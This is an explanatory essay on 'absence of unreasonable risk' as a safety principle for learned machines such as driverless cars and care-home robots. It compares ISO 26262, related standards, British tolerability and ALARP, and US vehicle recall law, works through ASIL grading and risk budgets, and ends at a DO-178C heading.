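# Absence of Unreasonable Risk as a Safety Principle for Learned Machines, and Its Relation to ISO 26262 and DO-178C

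## What does "absence of unreasonable risk" mean, and who decides what is unreasonable?

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk (AUR). A car maker that follows the standard promises that the risk remaining after its engineers have done their work is one society would accept in the circumstances, not that its cars will never hurt anyone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the standard for systems such as brakes and airbags, and limited it to harm caused by malfunctions. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, does not contain the phrase, but it too relies on engineers to specify behaviour in advance and to work more rigorously where a failure would do more damage. This approach is poorly suited to driverless cars and many newer robots, because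 they learn much of their behaviour from data.

A care home might use a one-armed, wheeled robot to collect cups of coffee from the kitchen, carry them down a corridor and hand them to residents. Like a driverless car, this robot is an embodied agent, meaning that it senses and acts on the physical world in a closed loop. Each movement changes what its cameras pick up, and the new images shape the next movement. The developers recorded people handing over cups thousands of times and used the recordings to fit a mapping from camera images to arm movements, rather than writing rules for moving the arm. A mapping from sensor input to action that is fitted to data is called a learned policy.

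A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as hot coffee or the robot's moving arm. It can hurt people only when they are within its reach, so *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) places the hazardous situation between hazard and harm. A cup of hot coffee on the kitchen counter is only a hazard. When the robot holds it over a resident's lap, the situation is hazardous, and the scald that may follow is the harm. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The developers can reduce it with lids on the cups and a slower arm. The risk that remains after all such measures is the residual risk, and a robot that moves among people will always have some. AUR is a judgement about this residual risk.

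### The chain of definitions

The wording comes from the vocabulary part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the terms one after another, each depending on others in the list:

- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.
- Unreasonable risk is risk that counts as "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".
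- Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.
- Severity is an estimate of how much harm one or more people could suffer in a potentially hazardous event.
- A hazardous event is a hazard together with an operational situation, which is any scenario that can occur during the vehicle's life.
- Harm is physical injury or damage to persons.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from malfunctioning behaviour.
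- Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or behaviour that departs from the design intent.

Engineers can estimate most of this, because probability and severity are quantities, even if they are hard to measure. The second line, however, leaves the decision to society's moral views and gives no procedure for finding out what they are. The word "valid" makes this harder, since it implies that some of those views do not count, and the definitions include no test for telling which.

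In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) describe a translation gap between society's moral concepts and the engineering criteria that should rest on them. The criteria can be unclear, incomplete or unsuited to the kind of risk at hand. The researchers also distinguish acceptability from acceptance. For example, a care-home robot could meet every criterion its developers chose, and the residents' families might still refuse to have it in the building.

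Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, regards acceptability as a social rather than technical notion, and wants people to establish who would find a risk acceptable, and compared with what alternatives, before calling it acceptable. In the care home, the operator saves wages while the resident bears the risk of being scalded. The robot may look good compared with a hurried assistant carrying a tray, but less so compared with a kettle in the resident's own room. Habli would have the people affected, or representatives they trust, take part in the decision. That seems right, but a design team has to set the speed of the arm long before any such meeting.

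In the car industry, the manufacturer is the first to decide what risk is unreasonable. According to Koopman and Widen, engineers usually identify hazards, analyse each one, and add measures until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, then treat the vehicle as safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. This is a gap, because a hundred unrelated hazards that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone together carry a chance of about one in 10,000.

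### Nearly the same words elsewhere

The idea predates its use in car standards and applies more widely. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, guides committees that draft safety standards of any sort. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context based on "the current values of society". It treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO adapted ISO 26262, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Braun and colleagues read both definitions and "absence of unreasonable risk" as equivalent in intent, though they prefer "tolerable" because "acceptable" is too easily taken to mean "accepted".

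The basic standard for machinery, including robots, is ISO 12100, and it uses a different criterion. *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2010) states that a machine should be able to do its job throughout its life "where risk has been adequately reduced", although Obi and colleagues credit the standard with the phrase "freedom from unacceptable risk". Adequate reduction means at least what the law requires, taking into account the current state of the art. A manufacturer can look up the law and survey what competitors do, which is much easier than surveying moral concepts. For a learned policy, though, the state of the art changes from month to month, and the law may contain no specific requirements.

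UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, goes furthest in letting the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Under this standard, a vehicle is safe if its risk after mitigation is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes the safety case therefore also decides what "safe" means in it.

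| Standard | Wording for safety | Yardstick | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | Current values of society | Health, property, environment |
| ISO 26262 | Absence of unreasonable risk | Valid societal moral concepts | Injury to people |
| ISO 12100 (2010) | Risk adequately reduced | Legal requirements and state of the art | Injury or damage to health |
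| UL 4600 | Acceptable risk after mitigation | The safety case itself | People, animals, property, environment |

Under these definitions, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the context. ISO/IEC observe that employers can often control risk at work through training, procedures and protective equipment, none of which a designer can count on in a home or a public place. They also single out people whose age or physical or mental condition puts them at greater risk. A care home is a workplace for the staff and a home for the residents, so a robot there operates in both contexts at once.

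### How functional safety narrows the definition

The first three lines of the ISO 26262 chain contain nothing about malfunctions. The restriction to malfunctions appears later, in the word "hazard" and again in the definition of functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk "due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that a fault therefore matters only if it makes the system depart from its intended behaviour. The standard does not cover whether the intended behaviour is itself safe.

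ISO 26262 defines safety in general but gives a method for securing only one part of it. Schildbach thinks this gap hardly matters for an airbag or a stability control system, because engineers know well enough what such a system should do. But suppose that in the care home every motor, sensor and chip is working, and the software runs exactly as its developers built it. A resident leans forward to pick up a dropped glove, a posture that hardly appears in the training recordings, and the arm swings the cup into her face. Although nobody intended the movement, it is hard to call it a malfunction, because a malfunction is a departure from design intent, and nobody specified what the arm should do when a resident leans forward to pick something up.

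Functional safety rests on the assumption that a vehicle which follows its specification perfectly is safe, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021). The paper gives two reasons why this does not always hold for automated driving. The variety of road conditions is nearly endless, so the specification will have gaps. Some functions, including learned ones, also have performance limits that come with the method.

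Extending the principle to learned machines means keeping the general definition and dropping the restriction on what caused the harm. The test is still whether society would find the remaining risk unacceptable in this context, but it no longer matters whether the harm came from a broken part, a gap in the specification or a policy that had learned the wrong thing. This requires little change in wording. ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262, keeps the same definitions of risk and safety and changes the definition of a hazard, so that harm can come from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle whether or not anything has failed. The practical effect is large, though, because engineers lose the document they used to check their work against.

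The idea of safety in robotics has also widened. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) traces it from functional safety in industrial robots, to limits on force and pressure for robots that share space with workers, to the safety of embodied agents' behaviour. The earlier concerns all still apply. Standards bodies have been cautious about the last stage. ISO's technical report on machine learning, *Safety of machinery* (2021), covers learned functions in machines designed to act within specific limits.

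### Where regulators and courts put the limit

Without the restriction to malfunctions, more depends on what "unreasonable" means. British regulators have spent about forty years on a closely related word, "tolerable". In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. Layfield thought that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and that the public had too little information to form one. HSE remarked in the resulting document that this attitude to industrial risk, and the word "tolerable" in particular, was new.

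HSE later extended the scheme beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, summarises the scheme's three regions. Risk is unacceptable in the top region and broadly acceptable in the bottom one. Risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

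ALARP requires an operator in the middle region to take each further precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk that the precaution would remove. The test came from the courts, and HSE bases its guidance on what they have required of employers. In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. In the care home, the duty would clearly cover lids on cups but probably not a human escort for every robot, since an escort would cost a salary and defeat the purpose of having the robot.

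According to the consultancy Risktec, hazardous industries generally set the boundaries between the regions by a person's probability of death per year. The limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and the broadly acceptable level is 1 in a million for both. HSE chose the limit for workers because it roughly matched the risk that high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced, not because a moral theory implied it. Risktec considers this limit quite lenient even for oil and gas plants, and it would be far too lenient for someone carrying trays in a care home.

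Despite this, tolerability of risk is still central to the framework of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Practitioners are less satisfied. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes how widely industry uses HSE's document and, as its title suggests, is critical of the results. One easy mistake is to apply the whole limit to a single hazard, when the limits cap a person's total risk from all hazards.

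American negligence law has no ceiling and goes straight to the weighing. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with no attendant aboard, Judge Learned Hand wrote the test as an inequality. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

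B < P × L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot without cup lids has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a scald that costs $50,000. The expected loss is $50 a year, so a reasonable operator would buy a $20 set of lids. Under Hand's formula, an operator could decline a $100 precaution against the same loss without being negligent. Under ALARP, the operator probably could not decline it, because $100 is not grossly disproportionate to $50. Both tests depend on P, the probability of harm, and nobody has a ready estimate of P for a learned policy.

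The dispute over ISO 12100 shows why it matters whether a standard sets a threshold for risk or a duty to keep reducing it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second draft of a new edition, covers machine learning and defines "tolerable risk", with "acceptable risk" and "adequately reduced risk" as synonyms. The draft failed in the vote. France objected that the definition is "too vague and subjective" and that the accompanying flowchart would let manufacturers accept risks they could have reduced, according to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), a set of slides from April. The European Trade Union Confederation also objects. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 'Safety of Machinery' Reaches Critical Stage*, it wants the standard to follow the EU Machinery Regulation, which refers to "residual risk" and does not recognise "tolerable risk".

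The French objection has merit, because the definition constrains very little if a manufacturer may stop as soon as it judges the risk tolerable and also decides what is tolerable. A note in the draft partly answers this by placing tolerable risk at roughly the level where further feasible measures would bring no significant reduction, which is close to ALARP. But designers will mainly use the flowchart. DIN, the German standards body, published a third draft, *Safety of machinery* (2026), with comments open until 14 September. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that the disputed flowchart is unchanged in that draft.

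### "Unreasonable risk" in American vehicle law

The phrase "unreasonable risk" was in American law long before ISO 26262 first appeared in 2011. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen. Under the Act, a manufacturer that learns of a safety-related defect must notify the owners and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and repair the vehicles free of charge.

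The best-known decision under the Act concerned truck wheels that broke. According to the trial opinion in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, General Motors admitted that the number of failures was "significant" but blamed owners who overloaded their trucks. The company had warned owners by letter of a serious safety risk under heavy loads, such as a camper body mounted over the cab. In Guide 51's terms, such overloading looks like reasonably foreseeable misuse, which designers are supposed to take into account.

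The appeal, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), is known as "Wheels". A later trial court summarised its rule in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). To make a prima facie case for a defect, the government need only show that the defect caused a significant number of vehicles to fail. "Significant" means only that the number is too large to dismiss as trivial, even if it is not a substantial share of the total. The Wheels court did not have to decide how much danger is too much, because the two sides agreed that a wheel breaking on the road was an unreasonable risk and disputed whether the wheels had a defect. Two years after Wheels, the same court considered when a defect "relates to motor vehicle safety" in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, the "Pitman Arms" case, and the majority found for the government without requiring a trial.

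NHTSA's reasoning in recalls is usually qualitative. When it directed Ford to recall about 185,000 Mercury Capris because wiper arms were flying off, the U.S. Department of Transportation explained that a failure in bad weather could impair the driver's vision and so create an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The announcement gave no threshold for when a risk becomes unreasonable.

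The American phrase is useful for learned machines because it never had ISO's restriction to malfunctions. A defect can lie in performance as well as in components or materials. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of a driving automation system that was working as intended, because its developers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen also describe a recall after at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, in which NHTSA acted on a pattern of similar losses without a single reproducible fault. The drawback is that such a pattern becomes visible only after people have had accidents. NHTSA has not traditionally considered whether a vehicle does less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces, a criterion known as positive risk balance. The manufacturer first decides what is reasonable, and NHTSA and the courts correct that decision afterwards.

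### From a yearly limit to an hourly budget

A yearly limit turns into a design figure once somebody states how long people spend near the machine. Suppose that a resident of the care home is within the robot's reach for 1,000 hours a year, a little under three hours a day. Let T be the tolerable probability of death per year and H the hours of exposure. For small probabilities the hourly budget is simply

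r = T / H.

The limit for members of the public gives 10⁻⁴ / 10³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one death in ten million hours spent near a robot. The broadly acceptable level gives 10⁻⁶ / 10³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one death in a billion hours. A care assistant who spends the same time beside the same robot counts as a worker, and the limit for workers gives 10⁻⁶ per hour. The last column of the table shows what each budget means for a fleet of 10,000 robots, each with one person nearby for 1,000 hours a year.

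| Limit | Probability of death per year | Budget per hour | Expected deaths per year, 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, maximum | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
| Public, maximum | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |

These limits cover all hazards together, so the robot can be given only a share of them. A developer who gave it a tenth of the public limit would be working to 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The limits also cover only deaths, and most dangerous movements kill nobody. If one dangerous movement in 1,000 were fatal (an invented ratio), a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would allow 10⁻⁴ dangerous movements per hour, or one every 10,000 hours. With frail residents, a larger share of these movements would be fatal, so fewer could be allowed. The limits also leave out scalds and broken wrists, which are harm under every definition above.

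Nobody set these limits with such robots in mind, either. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, finds little consensus on how much risk from embodied agents is acceptable in public or at home. A developer who settles on 10⁻⁷ is using a number from heavy industry and making the moral judgement alone. The number also limits only the risk to each individual, not the total number of deaths. With a million robots in service, each resident's risk could stay exactly at the public limit while the fleet killed about a hundred people a year. The public is unlikely to accept that many deaths in return for a convenience such as coffee.

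## How does ISO 26262 turn the principle into engineering requirements?

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways a system could malfunction, grade the danger each malfunction would pose, and apply the design and testing measures for that grade. The grade is called the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) and runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Once the engineers have applied the measures, they treat the remaining risk as reasonable. They don't have to calculate an acceptable rate of deaths per hour.

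Engineers usually draw the process as a V. They refine the requirements down the left side, build the hardware and software at the bottom, and check the results against the requirements up the right side. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the concept phase at the top left, when engineers define the system, analyse its hazards and outline how to keep it safe.

### From a function to a list of hazards

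Engineers first define the item, which is the system or group of systems that performs a vehicle function such as braking. They describe what the item does, its limits and how it connects to the rest of the car, without yet deciding how to build it. This is manageable for brakes, but Schildbach expects the number of requirements for an automated car to grow enormously and perhaps become infinite, because the car has to cope with animals, bad weather and other drivers.

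The engineers then look for malfunctions, using any suitable technique. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) took an ordinary braking system through the concept phase for NHTSA. They used a hazard and operability study to consider how each function could go wrong, and system-theoretic process analysis to find commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, such as releasing the pressure at one wheel at the wrong moment. They merged the results into nine vehicle-level hazards, including unintended deceleration.

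Engineers grade a hazard only after combining it with a driving situation to form a hazardous event. Losing brake assistance, for example, is a nuisance while parking but can kill someone on the approach to a busy crossing.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity (S) is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure (E) is how often the vehicle is in the situation. Controllability (C) is how well an average driver, in a fit state and with ordinary training, could prevent the harm.

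| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Most drivers can control it |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

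The standard sets out the resulting grades in a table, but Schildbach gives an equivalent rule. If none of the ratings is zero, add them up:

S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A.

A sum of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, gives the grade QM, for "quality management". At this grade the company's normal engineering practices are enough.

Exposure describes how often the car is in a given situation, such as braking in town traffic. The probability that the part fails is not a factor in exposure or in the grade as a whole. The grade reflects how much depends on the part working, and the safety measures that follow are meant to make failure suitably rare.

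Adding the ratings makes sense if each step on a scale stands for roughly the same factor, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. The limits for parts with a long service record fit this reading. A manufacturer may skip the full development process for a part that is "proven in use" if its observed incident rate is low enough. According to Schildbach, the limit is one incident per billion hours for ASIL D and rises tenfold with each lower grade, reaching one per million hours for ASIL A.

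### Losing brake assistance, with and without a driver

In July 2025 Ford recalled 312,120 pickups and sport utility vehicles because their electronic brake boosters could shut down on the road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025). These boosters assist braking with an electric motor instead of the traditional vacuum device, as Automotive Dive explains. A brief, infrequent but normal drop in voltage could cause a surge of current as the voltage recovered. If the surge exceeded a monitoring limit inside the booster, the motor shut down and stayed off until the driver switched off the vehicle and the electronics completed a sleep cycle. The brakes still worked, but the pedal travelled further and the vehicle took longer to stop. Ford knew of one alleged low-speed crash and no injuries.

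Suppose engineers rate this malfunction in town traffic. A car that stops late could kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Cars brake in traffic on most trips, so the exposure is E4. Most drivers can press the pedal harder and make up part of the lost force, so the controllability is C2. The three numbers add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

In a car without a driver, nobody can press the pedal harder. Controllability becomes C3, the sum rises to 10, and the same booster malfunction is now rated ASIL D. The table adds two other situations for comparison, and all its ratings are illustrative.

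| Situation in which assistance fails | S | E | C | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking at walking pace, with a driver | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Steep mountain descent, with a driver | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Town traffic, with a driver | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Town traffic, without a driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

Another team could reasonably take elderly drivers as typical and choose C3, because an elderly driver startled by a pedal that suddenly feels wrong may not press hard enough in time. The result would then be ASIL D even with a driver aboard. This one-step difference in the controllability rating raises both the ASIL and the cost of development.

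Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 for automated vehicles generally, which pushes most of their safety goals towards the top grades. Removing the driver also undermines the standard's tacit assumption that a faulty function can switch itself off and leave the vehicle in a safe state. For example, a brake booster can switch itself off safely only if a driver can still brake by foot. Schrade analysed a fully electromechanical braking system, which has no hydraulic backup, and concluded that it must guarantee at least low rates of deceleration at ASIL D.

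### From safety goals to requirements for parts

For each hazardous event that has an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement for the vehicle. In the braking example, the goal might be that the car can always slow down at a stated rate, even if the booster fails. The goal takes the event's grade, or the highest grade if it covers several events. Becker and colleagues wrote eight safety goals for their nine hazards, whose grades ranged from QM to ASIL D.

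The engineers then decide how the item will meet the goal. They may add a function that detects the fault, a backup that takes over, a warning to the driver, or a transition to a safe state. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V823* (2025) describes several of these in Ford's vehicles. When the booster enters its fail-safe mode, the front brakes still receive hydraulic pressure without the boost, and the electric parking brakes slow the rear wheels. The vehicle also warns the driver with lights, messages and an alert sound.

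Such requirements also need a deadline. If a car can go without assistance for up to half a second (an invented figure) and still stop in time, the electronics have that long to detect the fault and bring in the backup. Engineers call this period the fault tolerant time interval.

Each requirement inherits the highest grade among the goals it serves, and the more detailed requirements derived from it inherit the same grade. Becker and colleagues derived 198 functional safety requirements from eight goals for one conventional braking system. These covered the control module, pedal assembly, sensors, power supply and communication links, among other parts. In the development phase, engineers refine these requirements and assign each one to a particular piece of hardware or software.

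Software that matters little for safety can become expensive to develop if it inherits a high ASIL. If a parking display program shares a processor with ASIL D braking software, developers must build both to ASIL D unless they can show that the display program cannot interfere with the brakes. To show this, they keep the programs in protected areas of memory and use a watchdog to check that each task runs in the right order and on time.

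### Hardware that breaks and software that is wrong

The standard handles random hardware failures with numbers and systematic failures with prescribed methods.

A transistor that sticks at one value after years of use is an example of a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when this will happen in a particular car, but engineers can estimate the rate across many cars. They measure it in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. Schildbach gives targets for violations of a safety goal of 10 FIT at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL B and C. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, so 10 FIT allows about four violations a year across the fleet.

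Engineers divide this allowance among the parts. If a supplier's ready-made control unit has a stated rate of 3 FIT, 7 FIT remain for everything else that serves the goal. The full 10 FIT is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same figure as the care-home robot's budget if its developer gave it a tenth of the public limit. But the robot's budget was a limit on the rate of deaths, whereas the FIT target is a limit on the rate of violations of one safety goal, most of which kill nobody.

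Two more metrics limit how much the design depends on each part. A single-point fault violates the safety goal by itself, because no mechanism in the design catches it. A latent fault stays hidden until something else fails. For instance, the backup brake may have been dead for months when the booster gives out. If λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, λₛ the rate of faults that violate the goal directly and λₗ the rate of latent faults, the metrics are

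single-point fault metric = 1 − λₛ / λ

latent fault metric = 1 − λₗ / (λ − λₛ).

At ASIL D, the targets are at least 99% for the single-point fault metric and at least 90% for the latent-fault metric. In a design with a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, at most 10 FIT may come from faults that violate the safety goal directly. Of the remaining 990 FIT, at most 99 may come from latent faults.

Systematic failures come from mistakes in design or manufacture. Every copy with the same mistake fails in the same way whenever the same conditions arise. All software failures are systematic, because code does not wear out. According to Schildbach, they usually come from wrong requirements or coding errors, and testing cannot find them all because nobody can test software exhaustively. The standard therefore prescribes methods for software instead of setting a failure rate. These methods become stricter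 with the grade. For example, higher grades call for formal design inspections instead of informal walkthroughs, more precise modelling languages, and tests that exercise the code more thoroughly.

Ford's July recall fits this description. The booster responded wrongly to a normal electrical disturbance, and Ford corrected the response with new software. By July 2026, Ford and its dealers had repaired 287,314 of the vehicles (92%), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V488* (2026).

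Hardware can have systematic faults too. Just over four months after the first recall, Ford recalled 679 vehicles because their boosters could enter fail-safe mode unnecessarily. According to NHTSA, a manufacturing flaw in a chip had left some of its resistors poorly matched. The mismatch was within specified limits, and nobody had noticed the problem during development, validation or testing. Calculating how often resistors break would not have revealed it, because no resistor had broken.

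ISO 26262 does not quantify what its prescribed methods achieve, such as how much less likely a dangerous bug is at ASIL D than at ASIL B. This is tolerable for brakes and airbags because engineers have decades of experience with similar systems built in similar ways, but developers of learned driving software have much less experience to rely on.

### Splitting a requirement between two elements

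Building a complicated system entirely to ASIL D is expensive, so the standard allows engineers to split a requirement between redundant elements, each of which can meet it alone. This is called ASIL decomposition. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the grades of the two elements must add up to the original grade. An ASIL D requirement can therefore become two ASIL B requirements, one C and one A, or one D and one QM.

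In the driverless car, engineers might develop a booster and a separate brake unit to ASIL B each, as long as either can stop the car alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Independence is harder to achieve, because if both units shared a power supply, a single voltage drop like the one in Ford's vehicles could disable both.

Independence is especially hard to show for software. Schildbach cites research in which independent teams writing the same program were likely to make the same mistakes. Two programs written from one specification are therefore a weak basis for a split, and two units that work on different physical principles are a better one. A split into D and QM avoids most of the extra cost for one element, because the other must still meet D in full. It also lets engineers pair a function that they cannot develop to a high grade, possibly a learned one, with a simpler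 one that they can.

### Checking the result and making the case

On the right side of the V, engineers test the parts, then the assembled system, and finally the vehicle. Many of these tests deliberately introduce faults. Becker and colleagues drew up eleven example test scenarios for their braking system, each with lists of faults to simulate, and stressed that these were a small fraction of the scenarios a manufacturer might need.

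The manufacturer then collects the results in a safety case. According to Koopman and Widen's summary of the definition, ISO 26262 requires this case to argue only for functional safety. An engineer can trace the argument from a hazard through its safety goal to a line of code and the test that checked it. This traceability is the best feature of the process, and it depends on someone having written down what each part is supposed to do.

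### What the grades leave implicit

The ASIL determines how much work the engineers do, but they do not state what level of risk is acceptable or show that their work has reached it. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that the standard contains no explicit acceptance criteria and does not quantify how much its measures reduce risk. Engineers go directly from three ratings to an ASIL without estimating the risk.

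Salem and colleagues argue that this worked for conventional cars because human drivers provided an unspoken benchmark. People could judge a driver assistance system against a human driver's abilities if the driver could override it, or if it stepped in only where no human could have coped. An automated car has no driver to serve as the benchmark.

The sum rule also contains a moral judgement about how to weigh injuries against deaths. An uncontrollable event that causes light injuries in a common situation scores 1 + 4 + 3 = 8, and one that kills someone in an uncommon situation scores 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, so both get ASIL B. This weighting may be sensible, but few of the people exposed to the risk know that it exists.

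Because engineers judge each hazard separately, the grades are also a poor guide to the vehicle's total risk. Suppose a car has 100 ASIL D safety goals and exactly meets the 10 FIT target for each. If the failures are independent, the car will violate some goal at a rate of 1,000 FIT, or once in a million hours on average. Adding another 100 functions, each with its own ASIL D goal, would double the permitted total without changing any grade. Schildbach notes that finished systems usually do far better than the targets, but he thinks the public would not accept automated vehicles that only just met them.

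ISO 26262 does not explicitly require manufacturers to calculate the total risk or to examine how unrelated hazards interact. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks.

Judging events one at a time also makes it possible to understate risk by dividing situations too finely. A team could split "braking in town traffic" into braking in rain, at dusk, near a school and so on, until each situation looked rare enough for a lower exposure rating, even though the total risk was the same. The standard warns against choosing situations in a way that wrongly lowers the grade, but reviewers have to judge how much detail is too much.

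The largest assumption is still that a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. Koopman and Widen observe that, in practice, the industry presumes a vehicle is safe when series production begins and treats any safety defect found later as a lapse in development or manufacturing. No step in this process is designed to catch a mistake in the design intent itself. ISO explicitly excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from the standard.

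### An attempt to make the risk explicit

Salem and colleagues respond with a procedure called the Risk Management Core. They wrote it partly because a 2022 European Union regulation requires makers of automated driving systems to define their own acceptance criteria, and ISO 26262 offers little guidance on how to show that those criteria have been met. They draw thirteen risk management requirements from existing standards. Many restate steps of ISO 26262. Those that go beyond ISO 26262 come mainly from IEC 61508 and are to state the acceptable risk, estimate how much each safety measure reduces the risk, and separately estimate how reliably the measure works.

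ISO 26262 combines effectiveness and reliability in the ASIL, although they are different quantities. A backup brake that would prevent 90% of the relevant crashes when it works, and that works 99% of the time, prevents about 89% of them. It also adds some risk, since it may brake when it should not. The over-current monitoring in Ford's boosters likewise added risk, by switching off assistance that the driver needed.

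The procedure is a loop. Engineers estimate the risk, compare it with the acceptable level, add measures if it is too high, and estimate again. Let T be the set of behaviours that the designers specified and H the set of hazardous behaviours. The loop first deals with behaviour that is hazardous although the designers specified it, T ∩ H, and then with hazardous departures from the specification, H \ T. If r₁ and r₂ are the risks from these two sources, the engineers may stop when

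r₁ + r₂ < r_acceptable.

ISO 26262 covers only the part of r₂ that comes from malfunctions.

The paper's example is a fleet of 1,000 automated vans in Berlin that must stop for pedestrians at crosswalks. The specification treats a person near a crosswalk as someone who wants to cross, but it has no rule that makes a van stop for a pedestrian who steps into the road some distance before the crosswalk. Salem and colleagues assume that such events cause three near misses per van each year and that one near miss in 3,000 is fatal, which gives one death a year across the fleet. The fleet operates for about 8 million hours a year, so the estimated risk is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

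They base the acceptable risk on human drivers' record. Berlin recorded one pedestrian death at a crosswalk from 2006 to 2011, and people drive about 359 million hours a year in the city, which gives 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour. (The paper prints the annual distance driven as 8.623 million kilometres, but the calculation only works with 8.623 billion.) The vans' estimated risk is about 270 times the acceptable level, so the engineers must change the specification. They require the van to infer from the wider traffic situation whether a pedestrian intends to cross.

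Salem and colleagues do not present these figures as a valid estimate, and the near misses are invented. The human figure is real, but it rests on only one recorded death, so the true average could plausibly be five times higher or forty times lower. After the change, the event no longer occurs in either of the two scenarios in their catalogue, but Salem and colleagues set aside the risk that comes from an incomplete catalogue. They also leave the choice of acceptance criterion to society.

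Even so, the procedure improves on a bare ASIL, because an outsider can dispute a figure of one fatality in 3,000 near misses much more easily than a letter C whose underlying risk nobody has stated. However, a weak estimate can look authoritative when it is given to three significant figures.

### The third edition

The 2018 edition is still in force, but its replacement is well advanced. ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft hardware part on 14 October 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027, while Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) predicted the second quarter of 2028. Omnex, a training company, had not expected this ballot until late 2027, so publication in 2027 now looks more likely.

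Omnex also lists questions that it wants the committees to resolve, including how to validate machine learning, how to measure whether a set of driving scenarios is complete, and how to manage risk while the vehicle is in operation. ISO plans to rename Part 3 from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". However, the scope listed for the draft hardware part repeats the 2018 wording, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance.

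## How does DO-178C assure aircraft software, and where does risk enter?

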